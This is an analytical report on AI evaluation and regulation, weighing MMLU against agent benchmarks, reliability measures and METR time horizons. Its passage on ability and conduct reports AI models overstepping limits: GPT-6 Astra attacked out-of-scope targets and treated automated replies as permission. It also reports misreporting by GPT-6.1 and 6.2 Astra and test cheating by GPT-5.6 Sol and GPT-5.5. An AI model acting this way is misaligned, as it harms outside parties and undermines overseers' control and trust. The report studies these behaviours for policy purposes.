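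An agent also has to keep track of far more text. An MMLU prompt contains six questions at most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. In long runs, the scaffold may have to condense the record so that the model can continue. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentions such "context compaction" in runs on The Last Ones. Afterwards the agent still needs to know what it was trying to achieve, which approaches have failed and what its instructions ruled out. If the condensed record omits the shop owner's order to leave the payment system alone, the agent may disobey it, however well the model understood it at the start.

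### The same task, five times

Most agents are not fully predictable, and a task that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this separately from the average success rate, following the practice of aviation and nuclear engineering. They ran every task five times and calculated what they call outcome consistency:

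> C = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded at that task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents could both succeed 60% of the time but differ in consistency. One might always solve the same six tasks out of ten and never the other four, which gives it a consistency of 1. The other might solve each task in three runs out of five, which gives it a consistency of 0.04. An employer could give the first agent the six tasks it can do and assign the rest to somebody else, but would need somebody to check every result from the second.

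Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures in all. Besides consistency, these cover how well an agent copes with faults and changes of wording, whether it can tell when it is likely to have failed, and how often and how seriously it breaks the rules. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 in airline customer service. Over that period, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks.

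Most agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. From run to run, the agents tended to take similar kinds of action but in a different order.

These results come from two sets of tasks with one scaffold each, and they don't include GPT-6 Astra or its successor. All 23 completed runs on Zero Energy succeeded, which shows that an agent can be very consistent on a long and difficult task. By the formula above, any agent becomes consistent once a task is well within its ability, since always succeeding counts as consistent. Unreliability is therefore mostly a problem near the limit of a model's ability, and that limit keeps moving. Running MMLU five times would show whether a model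 repeats its answers to single questions, but not whether it can repeat fifteen hours of work.

Low consistency is also less reassuring about deliberate misuse than about accidents. A company that relies on an agent needs it to succeed every time, whereas an attacker may need only one success. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an AISI range, in 30% of attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. Defenders might notice the failed attempts, but the range had no defenders, so it didn't test this.

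### One model, many deployments

Even in the same scaffold, the same weights can give very different results with more running time or different permissions. AISI let agents on The Last Ones use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. According to The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest ones still improve steeply past one million tokens. A test with a small token budget would therefore underestimate the newest models most. Money is not much of an obstacle, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168.

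AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could further improve the results on Zero Energy. The task was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. Changing any of these deployment conditions could change the result, even with the same model.

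Permissions matter as much as running time. In another AISI test, the agents had live internet access to download tools but no explicit rules for using it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network, and AISI named the missing rules as a possible cause. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, so an agent with the same tendency could not have reached outside systems.

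The danger depends on both the model and its deployment. The model made a decisive difference on Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra solved every time. But a regulator who has only a score for the model knows nothing about how it is deployed. A homework tutor with no tools and an agent with an administrator's password may run on the same weights and have the same MMLU score. The businesses that deploy the model decide which of the two it becomes, often long after its release.

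How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether a person supervises it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Ability and conduct

An agent's conduct matters as well as the abilities discussed so far. Conduct is what the agent actually does, including whether it stays within what its user has authorised. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that testers should therefore examine the whole run and not only the final result. Two agents might both repair the web shop and pass every test, even though one of them copied the customer database to an outside server along the way.

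In September 2026, AISI published results from a simulated security task with defined limits. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people rely on, against targets outside those limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the figure as 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on outside targets.

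GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in other runs the model concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope but went ahead, for example because it judged the action harmless. These runs are the clearest reason not to expect an exam to provide evidence about conduct. A model can get full marks on MMLU's moral scenarios section by recognising which action is wrong, but GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised the limit in these runs and still crossed it.

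The comparison between the models is less clear than the percentages make it look. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour, and the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. The percentages also count only completed attacks, which require ability as well as willingness, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lower figure could partly reflect attacks it tried but failed to finish. In its own tests, OpenAI found the opposite of AISI's result: GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The two organisations tested the models in different situations, and a model's conduct may vary too much between situations for a single number to describe. For example, GPT-5.5 completed none of the supply-chain attacks but cheated in 11.4% of runs in a separate AISI study of security tests, according to The Decoder.

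OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because of the model's conduct. In internal tests, it completed complex tasks better than its predecessor but was worse at staying within the limits set by users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The replacement did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of conduct but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports,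 according to the OpenAI document quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A measure of ability would have made GPT-6.1 Astra look like an improvement. So a law based on even a perfect test of what agents can do would miss part of the danger. Good conduct doesn't remove the remaining danger, because a capable agent that follows instructions faithfully is useful to a criminal. In that case, the model's ability and any safeguards the developer has added matter most.

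### When knowledge is part of the danger

Agents also need to know things, which is a fair argument for knowledge tests. The Astra models drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals to get through Zero Energy. In biology and chemistry the case for testing knowledge is stronger, because a person can do the physical work and the model only has to supply the information. A single answer from a chatbot with no tools could then be dangerous, and an exam is a reasonable way to find out whether a model knows something.

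*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of how much a model's knowledge helps a beginner in the laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

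The main outcome was completing the three core tasks:

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

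The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it does little to rule out a smaller one.

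Hong and colleagues had chosen these models because they did very well on biology benchmarks. They suggest that the experts who write benchmark questions know how to use the answers, while a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often recommended the wrong materials for the molecular cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and much of the work depended on manual skills that are easier to pick up from a demonstration than from text.

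Other evidence points towards more help for beginners. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, states that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. It gives no figures for the laboratory claim. Hong and colleagues tested models that are now well over a year old and gave most participants only four hours of training in how to use them. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

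Even a law aimed at biological knowledge would need a better exam than MMLU. Virology, the section closest to the subject, has more faulty questions than any other. Its sound questions test general knowledge of the field, whereas specialised tests cover the practical problems that come up in laboratory work.

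## Do knowledge scores predict agent performance all the same?

MMLU doesn't test tool use or recovery from mistakes, but the models that answer the most exam questions correctly may also finish the most jobs as agents. If so, a regulator could estimate agent ability from a cheap exam, much as doctors use fever as a sign of infection. Researchers have tested this by predicting agent scores from ordinary test scores and comparing the predictions with the real results.

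### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, started from seven tests that involve no agent: MMLU, a school science exam, two tests of common sense, one of truthfulness, the school mathematics of GSM8K and the programming exercises of HumanEval. They used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to three numbers. Among 77 models from 21 families, three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation on a similar set of tests, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. They interpret the first number as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

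They then fitted a curve that turns the three numbers into an agent score:

> predicted agent score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers. The weights β and the constant α come from models whose agent scores are already known, and σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index. The predicted score is 12% if the sum in brackets is −2, 50% if it is 0, and 73% if it is 1. Because the shape of the curve is fixed, researchers can use results from weak models to predict the scores of stronger ones.

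The agent scores came from AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied tasks for agents. On each, Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of the models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the curve to the rest. The models used for the fit all did much worse than those held out, with a gap of more than 10%, but they report that the curve still predicted the held-out results accurately.

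This was a real prediction, since the curve was fitted without these results, but three results from two models are a small test. Ruan and colleagues also published predictions for future models in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new ones, including Llama 3.1 405B. Those predictions held up well too, but the ones they highlight are for tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, which don't require an agent.

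HumanEval had a large weight on both agent benchmarks, while MMLU was important on AgentBench and GSM8K on AgentBoard. The study therefore supports using a set of tests that includes programming, like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU, more than it supports a threshold on MMLU alone.

### A forecast for 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared several ways of predicting a benchmark score. They used 38 models and six question tests, including MMLU-Pro, and predicted the results of newer models from those of older ones:

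| Basis of the prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| General capability, computed from the other five tests | 6.8 points |
| Users' ratings on Chatbot Arena | 8.0 points |
| Training compute | 10.2 points |
| Release date | 14.6 points |

The errors in the table are for predictions of scores on question tests, so they don't directly measure how well agent performance can be predicted. To forecast agent scores, Pimpale and colleagues first projected the best Chatbot Arena rating to a future date, then estimated the agent scores that would go with it. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. Pimpale and colleagues chose these ratings because almost every leading model had one.

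A February 2025 paper forecast the best agent results for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, it predicted 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available ones. On Cybench, a set of computer security exercises, it predicted 55% and 66% respectively. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, six points below the higher forecast. That is close for a forecast made a year earlier, and it suggests that general capability carries over to agent work. It is only indirect evidence about exams, because the forecast relied on user preferences. However, Chatbot Arena ratings, which measure those preferences, share about three-quarters of their variation with the general capability score from the question tests.

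No score for the bare model can predict the gap between 54% and 87%, because the gap depends on the scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so a regulator who predicted its agent score from an exam could be off by almost 30 points without being wrong about the model. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) therefore uses both the model and the scaffold, along with details of each task, to predict which coding tasks an agent will solve, and finds that the extra information improves the predictions.

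### Exams and agents on one factor

A larger and more recent analysis includes agent benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) searched the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis for hidden factors that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. One factor was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variation.

Each benchmark has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. MMLU-Pro's loading is 0.825. Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a computer's command line, has 0.834, and τ-bench, where an agent talks to a user while operating software, has 0.818. If the common factor is the only link between two benchmarks, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

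> MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench: 0.825 × 0.834 = 0.69
>
> GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench: 0.943 × 0.834 = 0.79

GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, would thus be a better guide to command-line work than MMLU-Pro.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* ranks models on each of 17 benchmarks, compares the rankings, and finds a similar correlation, with a median of 0.73. The correlation is only a little higher between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than between benchmarks of different types (0.68).

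A correlation of 0.7 is strong enough to be useful. If both scores follow a bell curve and a regulator picks two models at random, the one with the higher exam score is also the better agent about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Exam scores and agent ability have risen together across many models, and anyone who claims they are unrelated has to explain that pattern.

### A 200-fold rise that MMLU could not record

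The evidence looks quite different when we follow the best models over time. METR estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, roughly 200 times GPT-4's.

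These estimates are uncertain. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times its central estimate. The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 also predate a correction in March 2026. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing a mistake in the statistical model reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Even 20% lower, GPT-5's horizon would be 171 minutes, or 49 times GPT-4's.

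MMLU scores had no room for a comparable rise, because GPT-4 was already within about eight points of the practical maximum. When the models had to write the letter of their answer, GPT-4 scored 82.4% in the tests by Mai and Liang, and GPT-5.1 scored 84% in the UK AI Security Institute's test library. The difference is too small to mean much, since the prompts differed and GPT-5.1 answered only a sample of the questions. But GPT-5, the version just before GPT-5.1, had a time horizon about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. A regulator who saw only the MMLU scores would have thought that GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.1, from 2025, were about equally capable.

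No fixed table can convert an MMLU score into an agent score. Models that scored about 83% could handle tasks of a few minutes in 2023 and tasks of several hours in 2025. If officials had worked out in 2023 which MMLU score corresponded to a dangerous agent, their answer would have been badly wrong two years later.

### The same tasks as questions and as actions

Two models separated by a long gap can differ in many other ways. A closer comparison keeps the content of a test the same and changes only what the model has to do. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act so that others adopt a particular belief. Each agent task has a counterpart with the same structure in which the model only answers questions.

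On the tasks about false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. If it had answered 90% of the questions correctly (odds of nine to one), it would have succeeded at only about 54% of the agent tasks. GPT-5 showed no significant difference between the two versions. The researchers conclude that it did about equally well on both, but their threshold for significance was so strict (p < 0.001) that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

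A regulator who tested both models only with the questions would therefore have overestimated one far more than the other. The result covers one unusual skill and two models, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does show that the gap between answering questions and acting can differ between models, so a regulator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### A second dimension among the benchmarks

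Differences of this kind also appear in a much broader set of results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component, general capability, explains about half of the variation. Once it has been removed, a smaller component remains that separates agent work from some other skills:

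| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Understanding images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

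A model that scores high on this component is better at agent work, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The clearest contrast is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They score about 130 and 129 on Epoch AI's index, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at the top of the smaller component and GPT-4o is near the bottom. GPT-5 is the lowest of all, but this component measures only what general capability doesn't explain. GPT-5's general capability was very high, so its low score here doesn't make it a poor agent.

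Epoch AI describes the component as "borderline significant", and many of the underlying scores are estimates, since few models have taken every test. One could reasonably dismiss it as noise, but it fits Anthropic's goal at the time of building models that were especially good at coding as agents.

Epoch AI uses this to ask why general capability explains so much. A single underlying ability may make a model better at everything, or the abilities may be separate and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both cases. The smaller component is slight evidence for separate abilities, and so is the large sum that developers spend on training data for particular industries.

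If one ability drives performance on both exams and agent tasks, a developer can't easily build an excellent agent that does badly on exams. If the abilities are separate, exam and agent scores rise together only as long as developers train for both, and a law that attaches duties to the exam score gives them a reason to stop training for exams. Goodhart's law would then apply to the relationship between knowledge and agent ability as well as to the score itself.

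### Why the correlation weakens at the frontier

The strong correlations and the large differences are compatible, because a correlation depends on how varied the models are. It falls in a less varied group, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Height predicts success at basketball well in the whole population, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

If knowledge and agent scores have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, a model that is one standard deviation above average in knowledge will, on average, be 0.9 standard deviations above average as an agent. The part of agent scores that knowledge doesn't predict has a spread of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, in the same units.

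Now keep only models whose knowledge scores spread a quarter as widely. Knowledge accounts for a spread of just 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 in their agent scores, while the unpredicted part stays at 0.44. The new correlation is the predicted spread divided by the total spread:

> 0.225 / √(0.225² + 0.44²) = 0.46

The last column of this table gives the chance that, of two models chosen at random, the one with the higher knowledge score is also the better agent, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

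| Spread of knowledge scores | Correlation | Chance of ranking two models correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half as wide | 0.72 | 76% |
| A quarter as wide | 0.46 | 65% |
| A tenth as wide | 0.20 | 56% |

MMLU scores run from about 25% to 88% across all models, but the leading models of early and mid 2024 were within two points of one another, far less than a tenth of that range. For a spread that narrow, the calculation gives a correlation below 0.1 between MMLU and agent performance, so using MMLU to rank those models as agents would be little better than chance.

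Several of the strong correlations reported above come from mixed groups of this kind. Epoch AI warns that its METR results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, this helps explain why time horizons correlate highly with other tests even though current models differ on them. The 156 models in the factor analysis presumably include many weak ones too, so its 0.69 probably overstates how well MMLU-Pro would rank the best agents.

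Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared the correlations between scores on MMLU, two mathematics tests and HumanEval across successive periods. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven models from the following six months, and 0.43 among four later models. None of these tests involves an agent, so even on different kinds of exam, recent models rank less alike than earlier ones did.

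Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, since the later models include some that developers trained to reason at length. Restriction of range is another explanation, because by then most models scored close to the maximum on several of these tests. The last group has only four models, so the data can't separate the two explanations, and Krakauer accepts that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. The two effects also add together, since specialisation makes agent ability vary more for reasons other than knowledge, and a narrow range of knowledge leaves less of that variation for knowledge scores to predict.

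He also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, which is striking because HumanEval was the test that mattered most for agents in the study by Ruan and colleagues. But MMLU-Pro appeared in 2024, so the comparison leaves out most early models, and it may include very few of the others. The result is better evidence that a narrow range of models lowers a correlation than that knowledge and programming are independent.

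This result is a problem for policy. An inspectorate with twenty models on the market already knows that the newest model from a leading company is a better agent than a hobbyist's version of Llama 2. It needs help choosing among the five or six strongest, and exam scores are least informative about those. A threshold for safeguards has the same problem, because it has to separate a model that can break into a network from a slightly weaker one that can't.

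A harder exam such as MMLU-Pro helps for a while, because it spreads out the best models' scores again. But no knowledge exam can predict differences in agent performance that come from something else, such as training in tool use.

### Ruling out weak models

A low knowledge score is still strong evidence that a model is not a leading agent, though a high score is only weak evidence that it is one. If we again assume bell curves, the correlation of 0.69 between MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench implies that a model whose knowledge score is one standard deviation below average has about one chance in 300 of being among the best tenth of agents. For a model one standard deviation above average, the chance is about one in five.

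This largely answers the worry about the screen that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, which drops every model below 65% on MMLU-Pro before running any agent benchmark. Few general-purpose models should score poorly on knowledge tests and still be outstanding agents. Restriction of range does little harm here because the screen only has to find weak models, which differ greatly from the strongest.

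The calculation has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that models vary naturally, as people do, but a company could train a model only to operate computers. Such a model might be the one in 300, and a company that wanted to avoid the law would have a reason to build it. Second, the relationship between exam scores and agent ability changes over time, as the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.1 showed. If agent ability at a given exam score keeps improving, a threshold that excludes only poor agents one year may exclude fairly good ones two years later.

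A regulator could guard against both problems by running an agent benchmark on a few of the excluded models at each revision. If one of them did well, the regulator would know that the exam threshold was too high or that the exam was no longer suitable. This would cost far less than testing every model as an agent, and it would provide evidence for the threshold, which a fixed number like 70% on MMLU never had.

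### Was the 2023 objection right?

Bleys made two claims against the Center for AI Policy's threshold, that MMLU would soon be outdated and that language models could not act autonomously. The first has held up very well, and even its timing was nearly right. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 70B, which came close to the 80% that Bleys had thought possible within six months. Krakauer fitted a curve to the best MMLU scores over time and found that it levels off at 94%. The curve is based on only seven points and fits hardly better than a straight line, but the 94% agrees with the practical maximum implied by MMLU's faulty questions.

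The claim about autonomy was wrong. The scaffold of Pimpale and colleagues had only three general tools, not the extensive connections Bleys had thought necessary. With a model from 2024, it could already repair a third of the software faults in the test. By 2026, agents were taking over simulated company networks in runs of more than fifteen hours. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models work on their own for weeks to rebuild real programs, some tens of thousands of lines long, from scratch. By July, the best model had scored 56%.

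Some caution about these results is reasonable. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that a time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work independently. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A score of 56% on MirrorCode also still means many failures. But weeks of unsupervised programming are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't be autonomous.

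Bleys might reply that the models of 2026 are a different kind from those discussed in 2023. This is partly right, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, a change that Pimpale and colleagues regarded as a possible new paradigm. But it is not the entirely new design that Bleys expected. Developers got much of the way to autonomy by giving language models more training, more computing time and the ability to use tools in a loop.

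Bleys was wrong about autonomy, which makes Bleys's other claim more important, because MMLU scores had stopped distinguishing the best models before most of their ability as agents appeared.

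## Are agent benchmarks better targets?

If the danger comes from agents, a law could test agents instead of using exams. An agent benchmark checks whether the model completed a task, so its score depends on the abilities that MMLU doesn't measure. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. Its unit would suit a statute because most legislators could picture a model that completes eight-hour programming tasks more easily than one that scores 70% on an exam.

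### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and has since enlarged the set of tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It first times people on the tasks, paying professionals in these fields, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2 hours.

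METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and lets the agent try each task in the main set six times. That makes about 1,000 runs. Software scores them, and people review the ones that look like cheating. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

> chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

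Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index. If a task is as long as the model's horizon, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Fitting the curve to the runs gives the values of h and β.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data:

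| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes | 21–105 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes | 32–132 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes | 27–170 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success rises from 50% to 80% when a task is one-sixth as long. Because the curve is symmetrical, a task of about 29 hours, six times the 50% horizon, would lower the chance to 20%. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 46 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

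A law would have to specify the success rate as well as the task length. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. Lawmakers worried about attackers, who can try again after a failure, would probably choose a success rate of 50% or less, while those worried about companies relying on unsupervised agents would choose 80% or more.

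A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper bound on its ability. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

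The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five, and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and more if any of them fail. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, considers the benchmark nearly saturated for this reason and doesn't take the 12-hour time horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

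In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a law required a licence at 16 hours, Mythos Preview could be anywhere from about half the threshold to more than three times the threshold.

Adding tasks does narrow the uncertainty. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported an interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from under two hours to more than 20 and asked readers to take it seriously. With the larger set of tasks, the interval shrank to 2.7–10.4 hours. But changing the tasks also changes the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes on the old set to 3 hours and 34 minutes on the new one. The new estimates mostly fall within the old margins of error, so the two sets of results are broadly consistent.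 Under a law with a three-hour threshold, however, GPT-5 would have become regulated in January 2026, five months after its release, without any change to the model.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always take the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. A model can therefore raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, but needs a great deal of improvement to go from 30 minutes to five hours. A 10-minute threshold would be particularly bad, because a small gain in ability could move a model from well below it to well above it.

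METR has since tried to extend the range of capabilities it can measure. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks far longer than the old ones and more open-ended work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and found none useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

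Open-ended tasks are closer to much of the work that matters, but they are scored by a person's judgement instead of automatically. A developer who loses a licence because a program failed its tests can rerun them to check the result, but one who loses it because a researcher did not find an evaluation useful will ask for another researcher to judge it.

METR's work for AI companies has involved judgement as well as measurement. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access and five chosen tasks, to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It explicitly did not aim to verify whether the model met a threshold in Anthropic's policies.

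### What counts as cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported the most troubling result for a legal threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests checked.

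Its time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

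There are good arguments for more than one rule on how to score cheating. A person may need 40 hours to solve a task honestly and ten minutes to copy the answer, so a model that copies it hasn't shown the ability to do 40 hours of work. This supports METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. But if lawmakers fear that a model could break into networks, its success at getting hidden files out of a test environment is relevant evidence, and a score that records it only as a failure omits that evidence. METR's usual rule also gives a model a shorter time horizon the more it cheats, so a developer who wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have less reason to train the model not to cheat.

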